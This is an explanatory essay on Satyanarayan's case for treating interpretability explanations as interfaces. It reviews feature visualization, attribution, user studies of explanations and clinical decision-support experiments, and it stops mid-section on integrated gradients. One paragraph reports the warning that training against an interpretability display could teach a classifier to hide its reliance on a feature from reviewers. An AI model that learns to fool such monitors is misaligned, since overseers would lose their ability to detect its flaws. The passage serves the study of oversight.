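# Arvind Satyanarayan's case for treating interpretability as interface design

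## The claim and where it comes from

Interpretability is the study of how a machine learning model arrives at its outputs and of methods for showing this to people. Arvind Satyanarayan, who researches data visualization and human-computer interaction at MIT, works mainly on how to show it. In papers published since 2018, he and various co-authors treat an explanation of a model as something a person uses, which they think researchers should design and judge as an interface. The interface is everything a person sees and manipulates when using the explanation: its content, visual form and interactions.

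The neural network GoogLeNet, for example, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Given a photograph of a Labrador retriever, each of its internal layers produces a large set of numbers. A researcher can list the highest of these in a table, next to the index of the neuron that produced each one. The table is correct but almost useless, because an index doesn't show what a neuron responds to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) replaces each index with a small generated picture, so the rows show a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur. The measurements are the same, but only the pictures let a reader ask whether the ear contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever".

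### Activations, channels and heatmaps

A neural network computes in layers. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the output layer holds a probability for each class label. People can read the input and output layers. The hidden layers between them are harder to read because each one turns the image into a new representation, with edges in the early layers and object parts in the later ones.

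GoogLeNet runs the same set of feature detectors at every position in the image, so a hidden layer's output is a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two dimensions give the position and the third gives the detector. Each number is an activation, the value a neuron produces for a given input. A channel is the slice of the block that one detector produces across all positions.

The pictures in the example come from feature visualization. A program adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron or channel responds strongly, and the result serves as a picture of what it detects. Collecting photographs that excite the neuron would be simpler, but unrelated things can appear together in photographs. If every collected photograph of a floppy ear also shows grass, nobody can tell whether the neuron responds to ears or to grass.

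Attribution estimates how much each input or internal part of a network contributed to an output. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used a simple version: multiply a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3 and the Labrador score rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of activation, the neuron's attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This is an approximation, because it treats the network as linear around the current input, which it is not.

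Attribution is usually displayed as a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the pixels that contributed most to the model's output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes two criticisms of this method. First, a single pixel is a poor unit of explanation because its meaning depends on its neighbours and a change in brightness alters it. Second, the standard map covers only one class at a time and doesn't let a reader pick a spot and probe further. These problems are partly mathematical and partly about display, and the article treats them together.

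### From charts to networks

Satyanarayan's earlier work on charts reflects the same way of thinking. He wrote a doctoral thesis on programming languages for visualization, advised by Jeffrey Heer, and the best-known result of their collaboration is Vega-Lite (2017), made with Dominik Moritz and Kanit Wongsuphasawat. In Vega-Lite, a designer states which data fields control which visual properties, rather than choosing a bar, line or pie chart from a menu as in most charting software. The designer can then combine the resulting views by layering them or placing them side by side. Heer's slides for the University of Washington's *VLDB Keynote* (2022) show a histogram, a line chart, a slope graph and several other charts, all made with this grammar.

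Vega-Lite treats interaction the same way. According to the abstract published by the MIT Visualization Group, its basic unit is a "selection", which consists of the input events to listen for, the points of interest, and a test for whether a given item is included. For example, when a reader drags a rectangle across a scatterplot, the drag is the event, the rectangle's corners are the points of interest, and the test checks whether each dot lies inside. A designer can then use the selection to recolour the dots or to zoom by setting the range of an axis. Programmers used to write this kind of behaviour from scratch, but selections let them reuse it.

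Satyanarayan has since criticized the family of grammars that includes Vega-Lite for limits on what they can express. Introducing a newer system called GoFish, Pollock and Satyanarayan (2025) point out that even simple-looking charts, such as mosaics and waffles, fall outside most of these grammars. Developers then add a special-purpose type for each, so users are again choosing from a list of chart types. A grammar for explanations of neural networks, like the one Satyanarayan and co-authors proposed in 2018, runs the same risk.

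Satyanarayan's case also draws on the view that interfaces are for extending people's own problem-solving. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) trace this view to Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could serve this purpose instead of only crunching numbers. Shan Carter later co-wrote the 2018 article with Satyanarayan. The MIT Visualization Group, which Satyanarayan leads, asks how computation can "amplify our cognition and creativity, while respecting our agency". Agency here means a person's capacity to form their own questions and judgments and act on them while using a system.

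The common way to make a chart accessible to blind readers is to write a caption that summarizes it. In a 2025 MIT News profile, *A human-centered approach to data visualization*, Satyanarayan objects that a caption gives readers a finished interpretation and doesn't help those who have a different question. His group instead built a structure that readers explore by keyboard, from the overview down to single data points. A one-line explanation of a model's decision has the same defect as a caption, because someone else has already chosen the question it answers.

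As of late 2026, Satyanarayan is a tenured associate professor at MIT, spending a sabbatical year with a research team at Inria, the French computer science institute.

### Who did what in 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has seven authors, with Satyanarayan listed second. The contribution note at its end describes how the work was divided. Alexander Mordvintsev made the first demonstrations in 2015, combining activations with feature visualization. Chris Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution. Satyanarayan then created most of the final interfaces, with extensive design input from Carter. Olah, Satyanarayan and Ian Johnson developed the idea of treating methods as building blocks. Olah and Satyanarayan turned that idea into a grammar, related it to machine learning and human-computer interaction, and wrote the text. Johnson and Olah coined the term "semantic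 dictionary" for the picture-labelled list.

So the underlying techniques mostly came from others, while the interfaces and the case for thinking in terms of interfaces are in large part Satyanarayan's. In talks from the following years, Satyanarayan presented Vega-Lite and the neural network work as one project, which supports this reading. The Radcliffe Institute programme lists an April 2019 talk at Harvard titled "Visualization: A Petri Dish for Intelligence Augmentation". The recording's chapter list, in Class Central's *Next in Data Visualization*, goes directly from Vega-Lite to hidden layers, feature visualization and semantic dictionaries.

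In an undated abstract from Northeastern University, Satyanarayan argues that people and machines can collaborate only if they share a representation of the task, one that a system can reason about and a person can easily manipulate. He presents Vega and the GoogLeNet work as two approaches to such representations. Vega's designers chose its vocabulary and decided what each term means, whereas GoogLeNet's vocabulary came from training, so nobody can guarantee in advance that its terms will mean anything to a person.

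By 2023, Satyanarayan's emphasis had expanded from uncovering what the network had learned, the subject of the earlier talk, to include people's understanding of it. He gave a talk called "Intelligence Augmentation through the Lens of Interactive Data Visualization" at Stanford University in 2023, and again in 2024 at the UCSD Design Lab's *AI and the New Information Age* in San Diego. An abstract under the same title at the University of Maryland includes a strand on using visualization to "bridge human mental models and machine-learned representations". A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and when it fails.

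### The argument

The argument below is a reconstruction, mostly from the 2018 article with support from later papers, because Satyanarayan and his co-authors never set out their case as premises and a conclusion.

1. Any explanation of a large network that a person can read leaves most of the network out.
2. What it should keep depends on who is asking and why.
3. The form of the display changes what people conclude.
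4. Researchers should therefore design and judge explanation methods as interfaces.

The loss in the opening premise comes from the number of neurons. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues count tens of thousands of neurons in the blocks they want to display, and hundreds of channels. Summing over the channels at each position shows where in the photograph something important happened, but hides which detector responded. Summing over positions shows that the floppy-ear detector mattered, but hides where the ear was. Showing every neuron preserves both facts but gives the reader too much to take in. Some omissions are harmless, since many channels barely respond to a given image. It is less clear that others are, because a long tail of channels each affects the output slightly, and checking them all would take a person hours.

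The article gives a technical reason why the choice of what to keep should depend on the question. It describes compressing a layer by sorting neurons into a small number of groups, and the sorting procedure needs a target. If the reader wants to know what the network detected, the groups should reproduce the activations as closely as possible. If the reader wants to know what would change the network's behaviour, they should reproduce the gradient, the rates at which the output responds to each activation. If the reader wants to know what caused the present answer, they should reproduce the attributions. A designer can compromise among the three, but no single grouping is best for all of them.

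This shows that the right summary varies with the question. The claim that it also varies with the person needs separate support, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021), which Satyanarayan co-wrote, addresses it. The paper starts from the requirement that people with a stake in an automated system can find information they can understand and use, and it describes those people by what they know and need rather than by job title.

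The premise about form is best supported outside machine learning. Visualization researchers have long had theories of how best to turn values into position, shape or size, and these theories are the starting point for the project described in MIT CSAIL's *Satyanarayan selected for NSF career award*. Two studies also provide direct evidence about the conclusions people draw from charts. Stokes, Setlur and colleagues, including Satyanarayan (2022), showed 302 people line charts with different amounts and kinds of text. Text describing statistics or comparisons led to more statistical and comparative takeaways than text describing the chart's basic elements, and the effect of each kind of text depended on its position. Wootton, Fox and colleagues (2024) watched 13 professional data scientists at work and found that interactive charts led, on average, to earlier and more complex insights about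 relationships in the data than static ones did.

Both results concern charts of ordinary data. They plausibly extend to explanations of neural networks, but confirming this would take user studies of such explanations. What readers conclude from a chart also depends on what they bring to it, as well as on how it displays the data. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied coronavirus charts on social media and found that groups for and against masks drew drastically different inferences from similar data. This is a reason to take the second premise as seriously as the third.

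Computing what is true about a model cannot be neatly separated from deciding how to present it, though a sceptic might want scientists to do the first and designers to handle the second afterwards. Someone has to choose a target before the grouping procedure can run, and that choice already depends on the reader's purpose. In one case from the 2018 work, the display also changed the research. Attribution usually runs between a network's input and its output. Once the hidden layers had pictures, it made sense to compute attribution from one hidden layer to another, so that a reader could click on a channel and find the lower-level channels that fed it. The authors concede that the calculation was possible without the pictures, but add that nobody would have known what the results meant.

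However, the premises support designing interpretability methods as interfaces more strongly than they support judging them as interfaces. A method with a bad interface may still produce a true finding, which a better display could later make usable. Judging methods only by how well people do with the current version would discard such findings.

### Three claims it is easy to confuse with this one

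The case for treating explanations as interfaces does not depend on attractive graphics. A semantic dictionary uses pictures because words lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would merge them all. Some visual patterns have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. For a network trained on sound, the same article suggests audio clips as the natural symbols. Satyanarayan's screen-reader tools are also interfaces, though they have no visual appearance.

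The claim still requires explanations to be accurate about the model. Researchers call this faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* devotes a section to the ways its own displays could be wrong. Some neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a picture of only a cat would misdescribe them. Accuracy matters more when an interface shows such pictures, because a wrong picture misleads people in a way that a neuron's index number cannot.

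Attribution has a deeper weakness, hidden by the straight-line approximation: the credit each activation gets can depend on the order in which the activations change. If an output is the product of two activations that both start at zero, raising the first to 1 has no effect, and then raising the second to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1, so all the credit seems to belong to the second. In the reverse order, it goes to the first. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues argue that this is no concern between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. For layers further apart, they rely on their experience that attribution from high-level features is more consistent than attribution from pixels, which is weaker support. Their standard for a trustworthy interface is that using it should not lead people to false beliefs about the model, and no display can meet that standard if the numbers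 behind it are wrong.

Interfaces matter to people with technical training too. The 2018 displays label hidden layers by internal names such as "mixed4d" and let the reader trace attribution between them, which is of little use to anyone who does not already study networks. Satyanarayan and co-authors later interviewed people who use saliency maps, including machine learning researchers, radiologists and computational biologists. An expert facing tens of thousands of activations has the same limited attention as anyone else, and needs someone to have thought about what to show.

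## A design space of interpretability interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens by arguing that machine learning researchers had built methods such as feature visualization and attribution but neglected the interfaces through which people would use them. It adds that human-computer interaction researchers had begun to build rich interfaces for neural networks but made little use of the new methods. As a result, people who wanted to understand a network got poor displays, such as saliency maps.

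The article proposes treating the methods as parts that a designer can combine, and gives a grammar for combining them. The grammar describes a design space, the set of possible designs, by the choices that distinguish one design from another.

### The grammar

An interface has one or more elements, and the designer makes five choices for each. The table shows these choices for a semantic dictionary (the picture-labelled list of neurons from the Labrador example) and for a standard saliency map.

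| Choice | What it settles | Semantic dictionary | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What the element shows | Activations | Attribution |
| Style of presentation | How it looks | Generated pictures | Heatmap |
| Substrate | Which layer it shows | A hidden layer | The input image |
| Atoms | How it splits the layer | Neurons | Pixels |
| Operations | How it transforms the content | Sort by size | Keep one class |

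A designer can change one row and keep the rest. For instance, moving the saliency map from the input image to a hidden layer makes it show whether the floppy ear at a position mattered, rather than whether a pixel's colour did. Two kinds of content (activations and attribution), two styles (generated pictures and ordinary charts) and four ways of splitting a layer (neurons, positions, channels and mixed groups) already give 16 displays of a single layer. The grammar lists these alternatives, but many would be useless, and someone still has to find out which ones people understand.

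### Building the Labrador display

The article's lead example helps a reader compare two possible labels for one photograph. It uses mixed4d, a hidden layer of GoogLeNet. For the standard 224 × 224 pixel input, this layer has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 activations per photograph.

The designer first splits the layer by channel and generates a picture for each one. That leaves 528 pictures, which is still too many. Sorting them by activation would put the most strongly activated channels first, but those may have little to do with the choice between the two labels.

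The next step is to filter the channels by their attribution to the output. As before, each attribution is the activation times the rate at which the score rises. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Channel | Activation | Rate for Labrador | Rate for tabby cat | Attribution to Labrador | Attribution to tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
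| Snout | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Fur has the highest activation but supports both labels equally, so it can't explain why the network scored one higher than the other. The floppy ear separates the labels by 1.5 − (−0.6) = 2.1, and the snout by 0.6. A real channel has 196 activations, one per position, so the program multiplies at every position and adds up the results.

Finally, when the reader hovers over a channel, a heatmap shows where in the photograph it fired. The reader can then check whether the floppy-ear channel fired on the dog's ears, as the explanation implies, or mistakenly on something else, such as a cushion.

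The same approach works with positions as the atoms. Each cell of the 14 × 14 grid then shows one picture of everything the network detected there, and a larger cell means a stronger response. The drawback is that an ear and its fur merge into one picture.

### Making the display human-scale

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues want displays to be "human-scale", meaning small enough for a person to take in. Their main tool is non-negative matrix factorization, which replaces a large table of numbers with two much smaller ones.

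For mixed4d, the program flattens the block of activations into a table with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. The designer chooses a number of groups, say six. The program then looks for a 196 × 6 table and a 6 × 528 table, with no negative numbers in either, whose product is as close as possible to the original table.

For example, suppose two channels produce 2 and 4 at one position, 1 and 2 at a second, and 0 and 0 at a third. A single group reproduces all six numbers if its strengths at the three positions are 2, 1 and 0 and its weights for the two channels are 1 and 2. The channels always rise and fall in proportion, so treating them as one loses no information.

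In the full case, each of the six columns in the first table can be reshaped into a 14 × 14 heatmap showing where a group is active. Each of the six rows in the second table describes a mixture of channels, and feature visualization can generate a picture that strongly activates that mixture. The reader sees six heatmaps with six icons. The two tables contain 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original 103,488, and only approximate the original data.

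Banning negative numbers makes the approximation worse, because groups can no longer cancel each other out. The authors accept this because, in their experience, the resulting groups are more independent and easier to interpret. Another drawback is that the groups apply to only one photograph, so a reader who has learned what six icons mean has to learn new ones for the next image.

The designer chooses which numbers to put in the table based on the reader's goal. The procedure minimizes squared error, so its few groups mostly capture the largest values. If the designer factors the activations from the example above, fur is prominent. With attributions to Labrador, the floppy ear becomes more prominent than the fur. Factoring the gradients can bring out features that the other two miss. Suppose the network has a dog-collar detector and this dog wears no collar. The detector's activation is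 0, so its attribution is 0 too, but the Labrador score might rise steeply if a collar appeared. Only the gradients would show this. Gradients and attributions can also be negative, so the designer has to adapt the procedure before using it on them.

### Designs that the grammar suggests

The article uses the grammar to describe possible interfaces its authors had not built. Koh and Liang had published a method for estimating how much each training example influenced a model's output. If a designer treats training examples as another substrate, an interface could use this method to show, for example, which photographs taught the network to detect floppy ears and which taught it to count them as evidence for "Labrador retriever".

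Adding the model's parameters as a substrate would let people change a network as well as inspect it. Reviewers could then give feedback on a model's reasons, which might reveal a bias too subtle to notice in its answers. Most of the methods are differentiable, so a training program could use this feedback directly.

The authors warn that training a model to look right in an interface may teach it to fool the people using it. Suppose reviewers penalize a classifier whenever a grass channel contributes to "Labrador retriever". Training might remove the reliance on grass, or it might spread that reliance over hundreds of channels, each too weak to pass the attribution filter. The display would look the same in both cases.

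### The trust test

The authors hold that a trustworthy interface should not mislead its users. They cite a similar principle from Jock Mackinlay's 1986 paper on automatic chart design, that a chart should express the facts in the data and no others. A bar chart of cars' countries of origin would break this rule, because longer bars suggest that some countries rank above others.

By this rule, semantic dictionaries are questionable. A picture of a floppy ear suggests that the neuron detects floppy ears and nothing else, but the calculation behind it shows only that this image excites the neuron strongly. Experiments could test whether people draw the wrong conclusion, and the article reports no user study. It relies on the authors' own inspection of GoogLeNet's neurons, including the range of examples that excite each one.

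### Experiments on feature visualization

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues soon tested the pictures on people, also using GoogLeNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw images that excited a channel strongly and images that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Ten participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were generated pictures, against 50% for guessing. When the examples were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

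A second experiment, with 23 participants, included a condition with just one strongly exciting image, which is closest to how a semantic dictionary shows a neuron. Accuracy was about 65% with a generated picture and 73% with a photograph, and experts did no better than laypeople.

These results count against one choice in the grammar, the style of presentation, and according to the article, designers could use other methods there. The article preferred generated pictures on the grounds that photographs can mislead people about what a channel detects. Borowski and colleagues' task can't determine whether they do. If ears and grass usually appear together, a participant who wrongly believes the channel detects grass will still pick the right photograph.

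Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than generated pictures did in every model, and people found none of the newer models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The test photographs had so far been those that produced the most extreme responses in each unit. When the researchers tested two models with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy with generated pictures fell almost to chance. So a person may recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly and still know little about how it usually behaves.

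In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason to expect this. A generated picture shows where a unit's response peaks, but knowing a function's peak reveals little about the rest of the function. They prove that someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest points, but nothing else about the network, has no guaranteed way to predict the unit's response to a new image better than by guessing halfway between them.

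Geirhos and colleagues also fed generated pictures of GoogLeNet's output classes back into the network. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated cat differed from those for real cats about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated objects did. They showed that someone with access to a model can change what the pictures show while barely affecting the model's accuracy. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence such as real examples.

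The pictures have improved since. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 174 people in which a newer method, MACO, helped participants predict a model's responses better than the method behind the 2018 pictures did. The study tested only units in the output layer. *VITAL* (2025) presents another method, whose pictures 58 participants found easier to understand than earlier ones.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the standard test itself in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should have given participants almost no information. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model, apparently by working out what the unit did not detect, and 53.6% of the time for another. Because these baselines differ, raw scores from the two models aren't comparable.

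In their replacement, people click where they expect a feature to fire in a new photograph, or describe the feature in their own words. Every participant saw a generated picture, nine photographs and nine heatmaps, a combination that the 2018 grammar would allow. The comparison covered six image models. An interface fails the trust test if it leaves people confident but wrong. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but their median score on the clicking task was lowest for that model, at 71 compared with 86 for the best model.

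The display was the same for all six models, so the differences in how well people understood them came from the models themselves. People did better with models whose features fired in small, well-defined regions. Colin and colleagues conclude that developers may have to train models to be interpretable. This limits what interface design can achieve alone, since even a good display can't give a diffuse feature a clear location.

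An explanation also has to do more than convince people. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field's problem to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis showed apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They note that attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. A designer could guard against this by running the same interface on an untrained network and checking whether the explanations look equally convincing.

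### Neurons with mixed meanings

Semantic dictionaries also rely on each neuron having a fairly consistent meaning, which the cat-and-car neurons seem to lack. In 2018 the authors suggested that an interface could show several varied pictures for each neuron, or replace neurons with combinations of neurons whose meanings are easier to separate. They added that a detector can be useful to think about even if it is imperfect.

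Much of the field then took the second route. The leading explanation for mixed neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in each neuron. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders, additional models that split a network's activations into a larger set of cleaner features, and studied those features instead of individual neurons.

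In 2026, several groups argued for going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

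The essay also revisits GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in its later layers on flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If this is right, neurons were a sound unit for the 2018 paper's dictionaries, even though the network it tested them on was flawed.

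In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model and found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some are mixed. They wrote a short description of what each neuron they examined does and published a browsable atlas of neurons. This resembles a semantic dictionary that uses sentences instead of pictures.

An Anthropic study suggests that such a dictionary should show what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both in a language model. One neuron is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, which looks like a random mixture. In both cases it adds the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed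 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The 2018 icons show only what activates a neuron, so they could make one like this look like more of a mixture than it is. Whether the study's findings hold for image networks is an open question.

Even if individual neurons were easy to understand, their number would still be a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody can read a dictionary entry for each of 286,000 neurons to understand one token, so a designer would still have to decide which neurons to group and which to leave out.

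## Judging an explanation by its users and their tasks

A designer deciding what to leave out of a display needs to know who will read it and for what purpose. Researchers had usually described readers by expertise, from novice to expert, or by role, such as model "builder" or "consumer". Suresh and colleagues found both descriptions too coarse. A doctor and a patient are both consumers of a diagnostic model, but they know different things about the illness and want different things from an explanation.

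### Knowledge and needs

Their framework separates what people know from what they need. It distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: formal (the theory in textbooks), instrumental (skill in applying that theory with tools) and personal (what comes from a person's own experience and culture). Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain (the subject the model makes predictions about) or the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model).

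To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers on interpretability. At least two of the researchers coded each paper. The table gives an example of each combination and, in brackets, the number of papers that mention people with that knowledge.

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training (15) | Use of standard toolkits (23) | Tricks of the trade (2) |
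| Data domain | Theory of symptoms and treatments (19) | Clinical practice (17) | Memories of similar cases (12) |
| Milieu | Theories of discrimination in lending (4) | Familiarity with voice assistants (10) | Values and attitudes (13) |

Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which are too broad for any single display to meet. Below them are seven objectives, again with the number of papers that mention each:

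- debugging or improving the model (21)
- complying with standards or regulations (17)
- deciding how to act on an output (13)
- justifying an action that the output influenced (21)
- understanding the use of one's own data (6)
- learning about a subject (10)
- contesting a decision (7)

The bottom level consists of five tasks that a person can carry out directly: assessing whether one prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, identifying what information the model uses, finding out how different factors influence its output, and learning its general strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives.

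Suppose a model labels a patient's heartbeat as abnormal. The doctor and the patient both need to assess whether the prediction is reliable before deciding how to act on it. The doctor knows the theory and has read many heart traces, so a set of similar traces would be useful for comparison. The patient can't read the traces but may know that a new medicine made their heart race that morning. A plain list of the model's inputs would show the patient that medication was not among them. Their other goals also differ, since the doctor has to justify the treatment and the patient may want to contest it.

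An explanation can be accurate and still not serve the user's objective. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that an extra $3,000 of income would have secured the loan. That helps someone who wants to reapply, but not someone who suspects the model of discriminating against their neighbourhood.

The table has almost no entries for personal knowledge of machine learning or for formal knowledge of the milieu, the kind ethicists and review boards have. Few papers covered contesting a decision or understanding data use, and those that did mostly gave legal reasons for these needs rather than building tools to meet them. These counts show what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what people need. The sample also left out papers that present a new technique without discussing its users.

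### Physicians reading heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tests whether a display that matches what doctors know helps them judge a model. Suresh, Katie Lewis, John Guttag and Satyanarayan wrote the paper. It became a chapter of Suresh's MIT thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (2023), which Guttag and Satyanarayan supervised.

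The model sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into one normal and three abnormal classes. It is right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% on the two rarest classes. A doctor who knows only the overall figure would trust it too much on beats from those two classes.

The researchers compared three displays. The baseline showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the stretches of the trace that mattered most according to LIME, a common attribution method. The second display found the 50 training heartbeats whose activations in the last hidden layer were closest to those of the input, and showed how many belonged to each class. Participants could lay these traces over one another to see whether they looked alike. The third display added an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen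 the trace and run the model again.

Eleven physicians and three medical students used all three displays. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, and the model had misclassified four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

| Model's prediction | LIME highlights | Similar cases | Similar cases and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

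When shown the highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven of them leaned towards the right answer and then persuaded themselves it was wrong. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found features of the trace to justify that label. When shown similar cases, participants more often noticed a clinical difference between the groups of traces, such as a missing wave, and used it to decide whether to accept the model's prediction.

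This large difference comes from a small study. Fourteen people judged four wrong predictions, which makes 56 judgments per display, so the drop from 73% to 48% is a drop from about 41 agreements to 27. Participants who didn't agree were often unsure, so the lower figure doesn't mean they reached the right diagnosis. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks. They also always presented the editor last, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

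The displays also differed in how the prediction was made. In the baseline, it was the network's most probable class. In the other two displays, it was the most common class among the 50 similar cases. Those cases therefore produced the prediction they were used to explain, whereas LIME only approximates how a network reached its answer. As a result, the study can't show whether participants did better because the display suited them or because it was more faithful.

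The medical students in the heartbeat study often left the editor alone because they couldn't think of anything to test, and said that someone more experienced might. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in studies because they share the same formal knowledge, but that knowledge was not enough for this display.

### Clinicians annotating notes

A second clinical study, which Satyanarayan co-authored, measured how the form of a model's output changes what experts do, using suggestions rather than explanations. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians, 14 of them still in medical school, to find the medical terms in hospital notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts.

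In the first stage, a clinician highlighted a phrase and the program listed ten possible labels. The list cut the median time to choose a label from six seconds to three, and people generally knew when to distrust it. They searched for another label 17% of the time when the list contained a right answer, and 85% of the time when the phrase was too hard for the program. But when the researchers removed the right label from lists that would normally have included it, people searched only 73% of the time. In these cases they found both the phrase and a correct label 53% of the time, compared with 76% for people using other versions of the tool.

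In the second stage, the program marked many phrases in advance and filled in a label for each, which the clinician could accept with one click. A comparison group had only the lists. Of the phrases the program had not marked, the median clinician with pre-filled suggestions annotated 58%, compared with 74% in the other group. On these phrases, clinicians with suggestions did 12% worse on average than they had in the first stage, while the comparison group improved by 4%.

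The clinicians did not notice. One clinician's rate fell from 63% to 37%, and that clinician reported double-checking for parts without annotations. All of them said the suggestions made the remaining phrases easier to annotate.

With a list, the clinician decides which phrase matters before the program helps, but with pre-filled suggestions many of those decisions are already made, and people look less hard for what the program missed. So presentation alone reduced these experts' initiative, which is part of what Satyanarayan means by agency. However, the comparison group had only three people, and mistakes had no consequences.

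Whether the pre-filled version is worse depends on the use. Clinicians who had it found slightly more of the terms overall, so it may suit someone who needs a usable record now. It is riskier for producing training data, because a new model would learn from notes that repeat the earlier model's omissions.

### Choosing a saliency map

Methods for making saliency maps often give different results for the same prediction, so users have to choose a method. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which Satyanarayan co-wrote, reviews 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, and identifies ten attributes to consider when choosing. A saliency card is a short document that describes how one method performs on each attribute.

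| Group | Attribute | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether repeated runs give the same map |
| | Hyperparameter dependence | How much the map depends on the user's settings |
| | Model agnosticism | Whether the method works without access to the model's internals |
| | Computational efficiency | How much computing a map takes |
| | Semantic directness | How easily a person can grasp what the numbers mean |
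| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects input changes that affect the output |
| | Label sensitivity | Whether it changes with the class in question |
| | Model sensitivity | Whether it changes when the model changes in a meaningful way |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Whether it leaves out unnecessary features |
| | Perceptual correspondence | Whether what stands out to the eye is what matters |

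The researchers then interviewed nine people. The eight who had used saliency methods had chosen them mainly because they were popular. The participants' priorities were incompatible when they ranked the attributes. One participant, U8, is a computational biologist who works with long chains of amino acids and passes the maps to biochemists. U8 considered minimality essential because the biochemists might otherwise have to check hundreds of highlighted features. U4, who develops saliency methods, inspects a few inputs by hand and wants to see every feature that influenced the model, in case one is a spurious correlation. A minimal map could leave out such a feature, so U4 preferred a less minimal method.

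These interviews show that people state different priorities. The study didn't measure whether people with saliency cards choose better methods or make better decisions with the maps. Four of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' professional network. The annotation study is also a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because its experts were wrong about their own behaviour.

### A black pixel in an X-ray

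Hyperparameter dependence can sound like a technicality, but one setting can make a fracture vanish from a map. The method in this example is integrated gradients, which compares the image with a baseline image that is supposed to contain no information. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its formula, which for a single pixel is:

attribution = (x − b) × ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

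Here x is the pixel's value in the image and b is its value in the baseline. The program changes the whole image gradually from the baseline (α = 0) to the real image (α = 1). At each step, g(α) is the rate at which the model's score rises with that pixel. The integral is the average of these rates.

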